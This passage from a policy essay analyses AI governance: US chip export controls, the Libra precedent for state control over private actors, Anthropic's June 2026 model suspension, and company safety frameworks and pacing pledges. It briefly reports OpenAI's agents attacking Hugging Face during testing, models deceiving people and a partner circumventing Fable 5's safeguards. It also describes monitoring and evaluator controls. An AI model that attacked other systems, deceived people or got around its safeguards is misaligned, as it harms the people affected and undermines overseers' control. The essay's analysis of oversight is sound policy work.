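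These controls can make foreign companies that want American chips help enforce American law against their own customers. In January 2026 BIS began to consider sales of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China case by case. The Chinese buyer has to vet its customers and stop barred users from reaching the chips remotely, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS revises export review policy for advanced AI chips* (2026). The BIS rule also requires an independent laboratory to test every shipment before it leaves the United States, and the applicant to list remote users from China and seven other places.

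The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have attached broader conditions to chip exports. It gave close allies almost unrestricted access to chips and put national caps on dozens of other countries. Foreign data centre operators could avoid the caps with a special authorisation. To qualify, they had to meet security standards, have no ties to certain foreign militaries, and show a record of respecting human rights or a credible plan to do so, according to CustomsMobile. The Trump administration never enforced the rule. Its design is still useful because a later government could add safety testing to the conditions.

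### The rule of November 2026

Until recently the controls had a large gap, because a Chinese company that could not buy Nvidia's best chips could rent time on them in another country. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, recorded in January 2025, the analyst Dylan Patel said that Malaysia had added about three gigawatts of data centre capacity in a few years, much of it for ByteDance and other Chinese companies. He compared this with Meta's worldwide capacity at the start of 2024.

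BIS issued a rule on 16 November 2026 to close the gap, and it took effect three days later. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that it knows provides, or will provide, more than a set amount of computing power to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China or another restricted country. Shipments to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand need a licence regardless of who the data centre's customers are. Buyers with American headquarters are exempt from the five-country requirement if the transactions are reported to BIS monthly.

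The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts this at about 750 H100 chips. If each chip performed 4 × 10^14 operations a second, 750 of them would complete 10^24 FLOP in about 39 days but would need more than ten years for 10^26. A Chinese company can therefore still rent enough computing power in one place to train a modest model, but not a frontier model. The rule counts linked data centres together, so splitting the work between them doesn't avoid the limit.

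Suppose a Malaysian operator legally bought 20,000 H100s before the rule existed and rents 5,000 of them to a Chinese AI company. It now has until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to get a licence for the rental or risk being denied future chips. In May, BIS had said that its guidance at the time did not require data centres to stop using chips they already had. The new rule makes the continued use of those chips depend on who the customer is.

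The operator also has to investigate its customers. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that if the operator cannot or will not tell a supplier who owns its customers, BIS will presume that the supplier knows of a prohibited use. The restrictions also cover renting through an intermediary, such as a Singaporean company that uses the chips to train a model for a Chinese company, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

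The rule also puts pressure on governments. The Commerce Department says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may restrict imports from them. Shortly before the rule came out, Malaysia's trade minister said data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use. The timing suggests, but does not prove, that American pressure contributed.

### What chip controls leave untouched

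Chip controls determine who can buy or rent computing power, but they have so far done little to regulate how safely anyone uses it. A Chinese developer does not get a licence under the November rule by testing its models better, and American developers keep their chips even if they test badly. CeSIA sees the controls mainly as an effort to deny China advanced weapons and economic dominance.

The United States also cannot use new licences to control chips that China already has or makes without American technology. Better algorithms let a developer do more with the chips it has, and the controls may speed up the search for alternatives. CeSIA cites American restrictions on satellite exports in the 1990s, after which the American share of the market fell from 73% to 25% in a decade while China developed its own technology faster. Nvidia similarly argued that limits on remote access would backfire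 on the United States, according to The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026). Nvidia stood to lose sales, but its argument could still be right.

### China's reaction

China objected to the rule the day after its release. Its commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026). Its foreign ministry called the rule economic coercion and "long-arm jurisdiction", its usual term for American law applied abroad (Global Times, *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*). A month earlier, the commerce ministry had protested when Washington ordered civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI, and had urged Washington to make good use of the two countries' AI dialogue (Xinhua, *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions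 on Chinese AI companies*, 2026).

China has carried out such threats before. In September 2025 the United States extended its export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies, and the next month China announced sweeping controls on rare earths, a group of metals that many industries need. Both governments then shelved their measures under a truce, CNA reports. Guo Shan of Hutong Research told CNA that talks on AI safety had probably become less likely, though she blamed the scandal over Nvidia chips allegedly diverted to China.

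The rule has done limited damage to diplomacy so far, since Trump and Xi held a friendly meeting on the day it took effect. The greater harm may be to both countries' incentives to agree on limits, because controls that work make the United States more confident of winning a race and China more suspicious of any proposed limit.

### Whether a few governments could replace a treaty

The EU's market and America's chips would be more powerful together than apart. Much would depend on which governments joined.

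| Governments acting together | What they could impose | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| The United States alone | Binding rules for American developers, conditions on most advanced chips | Chinese developers |
| The EU and others without the United States | Tests and incident reports for models sold in their markets | Models kept out of those markets |
| The United States, the EU and the main chipmaking countries | All of these, plus tighter control of chipmaking machines | Training inside China, military projects |

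The third group could produce most of a treaty's effect outside China. Belfield estimates that frontier regulation needs to cover only five to ten very large companies, and the United States could regulate its own by statute. Developers in India or Brazil would need chips from the group and customers within it. Each government could act through ordinary legislation, so the United States would not need a two-thirds vote in the Senate. The governments could also start with common tests before agreeing on everything else. At the G7 summit in June, Macron said some democracies would start building a platform for common standards within months, according to cash.ch's *G7-Gipfel*.

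But the coalition would have no agreement with China, so neither side could inspect the other or expect it to hold back. If the members slowed their own developers, Chinese companies could catch up. Chip controls might delay this, but more efficient training would shorten the delay. The coalition could therefore raise safety standards at the companies it covers more easily than it could pause frontier development.

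It would also need the United States, and the Trump administration has used its chip controls to preserve a lead rather than require safety. The EU considers its own law insufficient, and Virkkunen is pursuing global rules through the G7, the G20 and the UN because, according to Uuk, incidents such as the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face often cross borders.

### Development outside the market

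Laws that regulate a market have the least effect on developers that don't sell in it. The EU's AI Act also exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A Chinese laboratory could train a dangerous model for use inside China without having any obligations to the EU. If the model escaped its developers' control, it could harm Europeans even though nobody had offered it to them.

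The objection is weaker for companies that already sell in Europe. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during testing, the Commission could still question the company. Virkkunen says the Act covers a model's whole life cycle, according to Arab48. A company with a large European business therefore has a reason to be careful before release as well as after. Chip controls can affect training itself, but only where the developer needs chips from the countries that impose them.

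### Unequal voice and conflicting rules

Countries outside the EU and the United States are subject to rules they did not vote on. The Biden administration's capped countries included India, Israel, the United Arab Emirates and even Poland, an EU member and NATO ally, according to Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025). Under the November 2026 rule, Malaysia and Brazil may send comments until 19 January 2027, two months after the rule took effect. A treaty would at least let them take part in the negotiations, though the superintelligence draft, with its council of two, would give them little influence beyond that.

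Resentment can weaken these laws over time, because each country that responds by building its own models or chips becomes harder to regulate from abroad. After the United States cut off Anthropic's models, Macron promised more money for France's own AI industry in case cooperation failed, according to KSAT's *French president urges US to share cutting-edge AI* (2026). He also warned that nobody would buy American AI if Washington might switch it off at any moment.

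National laws can also contradict each other. Suppose the United States again barred foreigners from using an American model without a licence, but the model was already on sale in Europe. The European Commission could demand access to evaluate it, while American law forbade the developer to let a European official use it. Chinese companies could face a similar conflict, because rules introduced in 2021 allow China to order companies not to comply with foreign laws it considers unjustified. A Chinese-owned data centre in Malaysia might have to disclose its customers to keep receiving chips, even though Beijing had ordered it not to. Governments can settle such conflicts with licences and exemptions, but they have to negotiate these with each other.

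## Private currencies and the need for state permission

AI companies obey national laws partly because they need things that governments control. That dependence is also a reason to doubt that private governance can replace the state. If a government can stop a company whenever it likes, the AI rules that companies and private regulators make will last only as long as governments tolerate them.

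Private currencies are a useful test, because a large company has already tried to take over part of a state's work. In June 2019 Facebook, now called Meta, announced a global currency named Libra. Facebook had the engineers, the money and more than two billion users, but Libra never went into circulation. The argument from its failure has four steps:

1. A private organisation may be technically able to do a job that states usually do.
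2. To do it, the organisation depends on points of control, which are resources or permissions that a state can withhold.
3. A state that objects can withhold one of them.
4. The organisation can therefore do the job only while states allow it.

A private body that needs state permission can still govern something for centuries, although the state can change the terms. Commercial banks, which operate under state licences, create most of the money in a modern economy by making loans. The Bank of England began in 1694 as a private company. According to *Cryptocurrency and the State* (Reiners, 2021), its investors lent the government £1.2 million, mainly for a war against France, in return for a royal monopoly on issuing banknotes. Parliament did not nationalise the bank until 1946.

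### Hayek's case for private money

The economist Friedrich Hayek made the best-known case for private money in *Denationalisation of Money*, first published in 1976. He blamed the government monopoly on money for inflation and unstable business cycles, and wanted private banks to issue competing currencies. If one bank's currency lost 10% of its value every year while another's stayed stable, workers and shopkeepers would ask for the stable one, and the first bank would have to issue less money or lose its customers. Reiners quotes Hayek as having "no doubt whatever" that private enterprise would have produced stable currencies long ago if governments had not prevented it.

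Hayek described how well private money would work if states did not interfere. He did not claim that it could survive their opposition, since he blamed that opposition for the lack of private money.

Such opposition can take little effort, as American history shows. Before the Civil War, thousands of different banknotes circulated in the United States, issued by state-chartered banks. Shopkeepers kept lists showing how much to discount each bank's notes. Congress created a national currency during the war, and in 1865 it put a 10% tax on the state banks' notes. Congress had not banned the notes, but the banks stopped issuing them. This was not a full test of Hayek's idea, because all the notes were in dollars and the banks were not competing to offer a better unit of money.

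Sommer (2020), in *How is Private Money Possible?*, finds no flaw in Hayek's logic but points out that anyone can invent a unit of money, as the makers of the board game Monopoly did. The hard part is getting other people to accept it. Sommer thinks Facebook might have had enough users to manage this, and that it would hardly have mattered that Libra was not legal tender, since cheques are not either and the US government accepts them for taxes.

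Sommer considers state opposition a more serious obstacle. A government can regulate a company that issues money as easily as any other large company, and it can use laws against money laundering to shut a currency out. It does not always succeed; the United States once wanted to suppress Eurodollars, which are dollar deposits at banks outside the country, and failed. Even if governments left a new currency alone, Sommer doubts that strangers would trust it as much as they trust state money.

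Katharina Pistor, a law professor at Columbia University, thinks private money also needs active help from governments. In Social Europe's *Facebook's Libra must be stopped*, she argued that Libra would rely on governments to enforce its contracts, let it use their currencies as backing and lend to it in a panic. Suppose an issuer backs $100 billion of coins with $100 billion of bonds and bank deposits. If customers demand $40 billion in a day, it may have to sell bonds at a loss, which would leave it unable to repay everyone in full. Libra's issuer could not create dollars or euros to meet the demand, as the central banks that issue those currencies can.

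Pistor's example is the money market funds of September 2008, which had promised investors that they could withdraw their money as if from a bank account. When the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed, investors rushed to withdraw and many funds could not pay, so the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, stepped in. A defender of Hayek could reply that private issuers would be more careful if they knew nobody would rescue them, but governments would find it hard to refuse a rescue if a failing currency had billions of users.

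### How Libra lost its permissions

Facebook published its plan for Libra on 18 June 2019. Libra was to be a stablecoin, a digital token whose issuer ties its value to ordinary money, in this case a basket of dollars, euros, pounds, yen and Singapore dollars. Zetzsche, Buckley and Arner explain in *Regulating Libra* that a customer would buy coins from an authorised exchange, and for every new coin the issuer would add the same value in bank deposits or short-term government bonds to a reserve. The issuer would keep the interest, which would be $2 billion a year on a reserve of $100 billion earning 2%. This income resembles seigniorage, the profit from issuing money, which usually goes to the state.

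An association in Geneva would run the system, and only it could create or destroy coins. Facebook hoped the association would have up to 100 members by the launch, each paying at least $10 million. The design already gave states two points of control, because the association was subject to Swiss law and the reserve consisted of state currencies and state debt held through regulated institutions.

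Less than two weeks after Libra was announced, the Federal Reserve, the Bank of England and the central banks of Germany and France had promised to examine it closely. The G7 countries set up a group to study such currencies. On 2 July the Financial Services Committee of the US House of Representatives asked Facebook to stop work on Libra. Later that year legislators drafted a bill to keep large technology companies out of finance, but it never became law. The Bank of England also said that rules had to be in place before Libra launched.

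Some of the association's partners gave way before Facebook did. Visa, Mastercard, PayPal, Stripe, eBay, Booking Holdings and Mercado Pago had all left by the association's first meeting in October 2019, where 21 institutions went ahead. The partners' existing business exposed them to political pressure. Two American senators had warned Visa, Mastercard and Stripe that joining Libra could bring closer scrutiny of their other payments business. Libra was only a possible future product for these companies, so it was not worth risking their main income.

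In April 2020 the association presented a less ambitious design and applied for a Swiss payment licence. It now planned coins tied to single currencies as well as one tied to a basket of currencies, and dropped its aim of eventually letting anyone help run the network. It changed its name to Diem that December. In May 2021 it withdrew its licence application. The application was at an advanced stage, according to Fintechnews Switzerland's *Diem Withdraws Swiss License Application, Makes Bold Move With U.S. Shift* (2021), but Ortutay (2021), in *Facebook-backed cryptocurrency plans U.S. launch for later this year*, notes that the association had not yet obtained the licence.

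Under the new plan, a Californian bank, Silvergate, would issue a dollar coin and manage its reserve, according to the Diem Association's *Diem Announces Partnership with Silvergate and Strategic Shift to the United States* (2021). Diem no longer intended to issue the coin itself, but it now depended on a bank that answered to American supervisors.

Those supervisors were the last point of control. On 31 January 2022 Diem sold its technology to Silvergate, for $182 million according to DW's *Facebook's crypto project sold amid regulatory pressure*. In the Diem Association's *Statement by Diem CEO Stuart Levey* (2022), Levey said talks with federal regulators had made it clear that the project "could not move ahead". He also said a senior regulator had called it the best-designed stablecoin project the government had seen. Silvergate never launched the coin, and announced in March 2023 that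 it was closing.

Levey had a reason to blame regulators rather than weak demand or Facebook's reputation, but his explanation is credible because the association had lost partners, changed its design and moved countries in response to official objections. Governments brought about these changes without passing a law against Libra. In Gulf Times, Pistor concluded that anyone who challenges a state's control of money needs collaborators who are independent of that state, but Facebook had recruited companies that depended on the same regulators it did.

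### Private money that survived

Bitcoin is the main exception. Its users' computers keep a shared record of who owns what, and anyone can join by running the software. No central organisation issues it or holds reserves for it, so a government cannot stop it by refusing a licence or freezing reserves. In 2021, China banned Bitcoin trading and mining, which is the computing work that maintains the record. The computing power behind Bitcoin fell by about half, but recovered within a year as mining moved to other countries.

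This independence has made Bitcoin less useful as money. Its software limits the supply of coins regardless of demand, so the price swings widely. Zetzsche and colleagues conclude that it works only for instantaneous payments and is not really money. Governments can also restrict the exchanges where people swap bitcoins for dollars, because those businesses need bank accounts. Bitcoin shows that a private system can survive without state permission, but it has not replaced the dollar or the euro for everyday payments.

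Ordinary stablecoins are a harder case for the argument. Tether, the largest, began in 2014 and grew for a decade without a federal licence in the United States. In 2021 New York's attorney general made the companies behind it pay $18.5 million and stop serving New Yorkers, but Tether kept growing elsewhere. Other issuers worked under licences from individual US states.

Congress then created a federal licence in the GENIUS Act, which President Trump signed on 18 July 2025. As enacted, its main provisions take effect by 18 January 2027. Only approved issuers will be able to issue payment stablecoins in the United States. They must hold at least a dollar of safe assets, such as cash or short-term government debt, for every dollar of coins, and may not pay interest to coin holders. A listed company whose main business is not finance, such as Meta, also needs the unanimous approval of a committee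 made up of the treasury secretary and the heads of two bank regulators.

Stablecoins show that private money can grow first and get formal permission later. Pistor, a critic of Libra, warned of this danger in 2019, arguing that government silence would amount to approval. But the stablecoins that succeeded also threatened governments less than Libra did. A dollar stablecoin leaves the Federal Reserve in charge of what a dollar is worth, and its issuer buys American government debt to back the coin. The United States licensed dollar stablecoins, which strengthened its currency, after helping to stop Libra, which might have competed with it.

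### What AI companies need from states

If the leading American developers set up a private body to decide when a model is safe to release, the government could overrule that body without abolishing it. It could order one of the developers to withhold a model the body had approved, and the developer would have to either break the law or ignore the body's decision. The private rules would depend on the state because the companies that follow them are subject to its laws. The table lists the main points of control over a developer.

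| Point of control | What a government could do | What the company might do |
|---|---|---|
| Company registration | Ask a court to dissolve the company or disqualify its directors | Register abroad, though its staff and equipment are harder to move |
| Chips | Refuse licences for new ones | Keep using those it already has |
| Electricity | Refuse a grid connection or order a supplier to cut it off | Generate its own power, which usually requires permits too |
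| Data centres | Refuse planning permission or close the site | Rent computers in another country |
| Payment | Order banks and card companies to stop serving it | Use foreign banks or cryptocurrency |
| Customers | Ban sales or stop public bodies from buying | Sell elsewhere or give the model away |

These controls work at very different speeds. Refusing new chips might not hurt a company for a year, while cutting off a data centre's electricity would stop it immediately. Different governments may also hold these controls, as when an American company runs Taiwanese-made chips in Malaysia and sells the results in Europe. The company's home government usually has the most power, because it has authority over the company itself and the people who run it.

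A government can have physical control of something without having the legal right to use it. An American president could not lawfully order an electricity company to disconnect a developer just because he disliked the developer's safety rules. He would need a statute that allowed it, and the developer could challenge him in court. Chinese courts would be much less likely to stop the Chinese government from doing the same.

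Nobody was using Libra when regulators blocked it, so nobody lost a service. A government would lose much more by shutting down a leading AI company, as would the EU by ordering a popular model off the market. The more a country depends on an AI company, the less that company has to fear from threats of a shutdown or ban.

When governments opposed Libra, their central banks already issued money and did not want a rival. Most governments have no comparable agency that decides when a frontier model is safe, so they may be glad to let others do some of that work. Licensed private regulators would also have the state's permission from the start.

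### The suspension of June 2026

In a letter on 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department barred foreigners from using Anthropic's two strongest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban covered even foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone within hours because it could not reliably tell which users were foreign. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) identifies this as the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

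The dispute was about whether Anthropic's own safety rules were good enough. Anthropic had set Fable 5, the version for general release, to pass questions on subjects such as cybersecurity and biology to an older model. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, said a trusted partner of both sides then found a way around these safeguards. The partner was reportedly Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Sacks said Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model.

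Anthropic replied that the weakness was narrow and that other public models had it too. It objected to recalling a product with hundreds of millions of users on that basis, according to LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access*. Days earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for the government to have the power to block dangerous models, but he wanted outside assessments and protection against arbitrary decisions.

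The Commerce Department had used an "is informed" letter, which tells a single company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. The department can send these letters privately and without consulting anyone first. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the department had often sent them to companies selling chips or chipmaking equipment to China, but had never sent one this broad. A company that wilfully breaks American export law can face criminal fines of up to $1 million for each violation, and the people responsible can go to prison for up to 20 years.

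The letter, which Bloomberg published on 16 June, cited a regulation on military intelligence users in a limited group of countries, including China and Russia, and a section of the Export Control Reform Act on temporary controls over emerging technology. Neither clearly supports an order against every foreigner.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains a further problem. Under the export rules, showing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner in the United States can count as exporting it, but only if it is "released" to that person. A Fable 5 user sends questions and receives answers without seeing the model's weights or code. The department had previously decided that potential access to technology alone was not a release, and that cloud computing was a service outside the rules.

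The government's best argument would be that users can partly copy a model by asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the replies. However, the export rules do not treat giving a foreigner finished software as a release, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work out the source code from it. The order had a stronger legal basis for covering foreign employees who worked directly with the weights.

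Congress may have had similar doubts about the existing law. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to foreigners who use American technology remotely. The company Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June, but Anthropic had complied long before any judge could rule.

The government began easing its restrictions on 26 June, when it allowed roughly a hundred American institutions to use Mythos 5. According to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*, foreign employees of those institutions and of Anthropic could use it too. The government lifted the remaining restrictions on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day. Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that Anthropic had promised to address security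 risks and to work with the government on standards for future models. OpenAI received no order, but at the government's request it first released GPT-5.6 Sol only to partners that the administration had approved.

The suspension strongly supports the claim that private AI rules depend on the state's consent. Anthropic's judgment that Fable 5 was safe enough to sell held only until the Commerce Department disagreed. As with Libra, the government prevailed without a new law, and one of the company's partners helped cause the crisis. But the government also had reasons to settle. Rozenshtein thought a long ban could damage confidence in the whole American AI industry.

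The order was also narrower than its effects suggest. It restricted who could use two models, but did not stop Anthropic from training new ones or require it to delete anything. Anthropic's American employees could lawfully have kept working with both models.

### Where the comparison breaks down

A currency is worthless if nobody else will accept it, so stopping a company's sales would have ended Libra. Stopping an AI developer's sales would take away its income but leave its model just as capable. Someone with the only copy of a powerful model could still use it to write software or break into a bank's network. Control over payment and customers is therefore a weaker way to limit what AI can do than control over chips, electricity and data centres, particularly if a rich investor or an army is paying for the work.

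Models with published weights are closer to Bitcoin than to Libra, because the developer cannot recall the copies. A letter like the one to Anthropic would come too late after publication. American export rules also make an exception for software that is already widely available.

A published model may be even harder to suppress than Bitcoin. Bitcoin works only while enough people keep its shared record, but a copied model can run on one owner's computers. But a published model soon falls behind newer ones, while a Bitcoin user can keep the same system for decades. The model's successor has to come from a developer with a large supply of computing power, and a government can find that developer and stop the successor if it acts before publication.

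The response to Libra was also unusually international. Central banks and ministers in several countries opposed it within weeks. They needed no treaty, because each country could refuse permission within its borders, and they acted together because Libra threatened a power they all held. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, warned American legislators that China was developing a digital payment system, but Pistor notes that this did not persuade them to allow Libra.

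The same warning applies much more strongly to AI, because American and Chinese leaders see their own developers as national assets. The US government stopped worldwide use of two American models within a few hours, but it could not have done that to a Chinese model running in China. Its power over Anthropic also gave the Chinese government no reason to restrain companies such as DeepSeek.

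## Rules the AI companies set for themselves

A developer's own rules usually determine how it tests a frontier model and when it releases it. Governments rarely intervene, although the US government overruled Anthropic's judgment about Fable 5 in June 2026. Company rules have also influenced legislators. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes company safety frameworks as a foundation for frontier AI laws in California, New York and the EU.

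### How a safety framework works

A safety framework sets out what a company will do if its models become dangerous in particular ways. Suppose a developer sets its threshold at a model that could help a beginner make a biological weapon. Its staff design a test for that ability, run it on each new model and judge the result. If a model crosses the threshold, the company must add safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous answers and stronger protection against theft of the model's weights. Company executives then judge whether the safeguards are good enough and decide whether to release the model.

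OpenAI's version, the Preparedness Framework, was revised in April 2025 and covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. A model that reaches the "High" level in any of these needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" needs them during development too. An internal group of safety staff reviews the evidence and makes recommendations to OpenAI's leaders, who make the final decision.

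A company can still release a model that crosses one of its own risk thresholds. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical level for cyberattacks. It began releasing the model two days later and limited the strongest cyber abilities to a small group of testers. This precaution may have been reasonable, but OpenAI itself decided whether it was enough.

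Anthropic's framework is the Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic (2026) calls voluntary. The current policy contains recommendations for the whole industry, a roadmap for Anthropic's own safety work, and risk reports with provisions for outside review.

### Anthropic's weaker promise to pause

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, defined levels of capability and the safeguards each required. GovAI explains that the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put the safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still called this "a public commitment not to train or deploy" potentially catastrophic models without adequate protection.

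Anthropic weakened the promise in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that month that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

A promise with that condition may never apply. Suppose three companies are each two months apart, and each promises to pause a dangerous project only if it is at least six months ahead. None would have to pause, however dangerous its project. Amodei has said that leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so the example is close to the real race. A related exception in OpenAI's framework lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

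A serious argument supports the change. Companies face the same assurance game as countries, and if Anthropic paused alone, the danger from its rivals would remain. A company that will hold back only if its rivals do should say so, because an unconditional promise that it later breaks would mislead everyone who relied on it.

But the change also shows that others can rely little on a company's promise once keeping it would hurt the company. In 2023 Anthropic was promising to stop at some future point, and the sacrifice was hypothetical. By 2026 its models were much more capable and its competitors were close behind. No regulator or court had to approve the revision, and rivals that had counted on Anthropic's restraint could do nothing to prevent it.

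### The employees' letter and Amodei's proposal

Companies that won't slow down alone could try to slow down together. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published the statement "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that senior executives signed it. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026).

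The signatories asked for the ability to slow down, not an immediate slowdown, which helps explain why so many people at competing companies could sign. OpenAI supported the effort as a company. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's statement that AI development might one day accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it.

Anthropic's chief executive went further on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), arguing that AI was starting to build its own successors and that safety work could not keep up. He thinks a pause would have achieved little in 2023, because models then were too weak to reveal much about the dangers of later ones. Current models can act as agents and deceive people, so he believes researchers could now use an extra year or two to reduce the risk greatly.

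Amodei proposed three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators continuous access similar to an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law made this difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else.

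OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same day to match that commitment, writing "We will do the same," according to *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development* (Singh, 2026). Elon Musk, who runs the AI developer xAI, endorsed the essay but made no pledge.

### What the outside evaluators can see

Evaluators could make an agreement on the pace of AI development easier to keep. If OpenAI and Anthropic both let the same trusted evaluator inspect them, each could learn whether the other was keeping its promise without either revealing its secrets to the other. A government inspectorate would do the same for a treaty.

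In October Anthropic gave six employees of METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, office space, company computers and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can demand narrow redactions, which METR can question publicly without revealing the redacted content.

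Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, which works on biological threats, is reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report and needs approval to publish. Reuters found that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, because they feared losing trade secrets. Anthropic later became more flexible. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi welcomes the access but thinks it falls short of what the companies promised.

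Six people may also be too few. If Anthropic produced 600 safety-related documents a week and each evaluator could study 20, the team would read a fifth of them and would probably miss a problem that appeared in only one. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs makes a similar objection in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He points out that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners, who work from decades of established procedure. Bank examiners also answer to the state, while Anthropic chose METR and could presumably end the arrangement.

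### Anthropic's 14-day wait

Amodei added specific figures to his proposal in a second essay, published on 30 November. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls for a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and broader rules on pace. Under the speed limit, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one.

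Anthropic has adopted a shorter wait of 14 days as an experiment. It also delayed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Anthropic wanted the time to improve security and alignment (making a model pursue the aims its developers intend).

The mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers Anthropic's 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that there might be six more generations of models between the start of rapid self-improvement and extremely dangerous AI. Anthropic's waits would then add at most 84 days in total, while the proposed law would add 360 to 540. Both delays would be shorter in practice because researchers could keep using the previous model.

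The six-week delay is better evidence that a company can restrain itself, because Anthropic could lose part of its lead by waiting. But a leader can delay more easily than a company in third place. Google did not follow. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), which is hostile to Amodei's plan, counts four new Gemini 4 models from Google between mid-October and 18 November.

### The White House accord

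The widest American commitment so far is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026. President Trump signed it with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* describes its four layers of control. Each company should have:

- controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and keep them from hacking other systems;
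- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of its board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord does not name a common auditor or a testing method. One company could therefore hire a demanding evaluator for six months while another paid for a brief review, and both could claim to have complied.

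Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force. The chief executive of Microsoft and the founder of Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage* notes that the text is 308 words and sets no deadlines or penalties. It also argues that the signatories already had all four layers and had asked earlier that month for stricter rules.

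A company that falsely claimed to have kept the accord might still face action from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection and competition law and can act against companies that deceive the public. For example, the FTC might pursue a company that claimed to have an independent auditor but had none. A company that openly dismissed its auditor would probably not face such action.

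The government's follow-up has mostly concerned its own organisation. Trump considered a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety, and Gizmodo reported in October that he had chosen Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to head a "Super Intelligence Force". Anthropic's arrangement with METR fits the accord's third layer, but Anthropic had promised it more than two weeks before the accord was signed. According to the accord, "it may make sense to codify these steps", so the text could become a first draft of a law.

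### When an agreement to slow down breaks competition law

A company that slows down alone does not break American competition law, but companies that agree to slow down together might. The Sherman Act prohibits agreements between rivals that unreasonably restrain trade. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that a court could see such a pact as an agreement to restrict output or slow innovation. An existing statute on joint research offers only partial protection.

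If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed not to release a new frontier model before June, their customers would have to wait, and none of the three would risk losing business to a faster rival. The agreement would resemble an ordinary cartel, even if the companies sincerely wanted to prevent a disaster. A common safety test that each company applied on its own would probably be easier to defend under competition law, even if it delayed some releases.

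John Bergmayer of the campaign group Public Knowledge thinks the companies made their position worse by talking about slowing down rather than about shared safety procedures. He expects competition economists to look first at whether an agreement reduces output. David Lawrence, a former policy director in the Justice Department's antitrust division, disagrees, arguing that preventing a catastrophe increases output and that the law protects restrictions needed to do so. Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* reports both views.

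Cooperation can also produce standards that are too low. European carmakers worked together on technology to clean exhaust fumes, then agreed not to do better than the law required. The European Commission fined them about $1 billion. AI companies that agreed on a common level of safeguards might likewise stop trying to exceed it.

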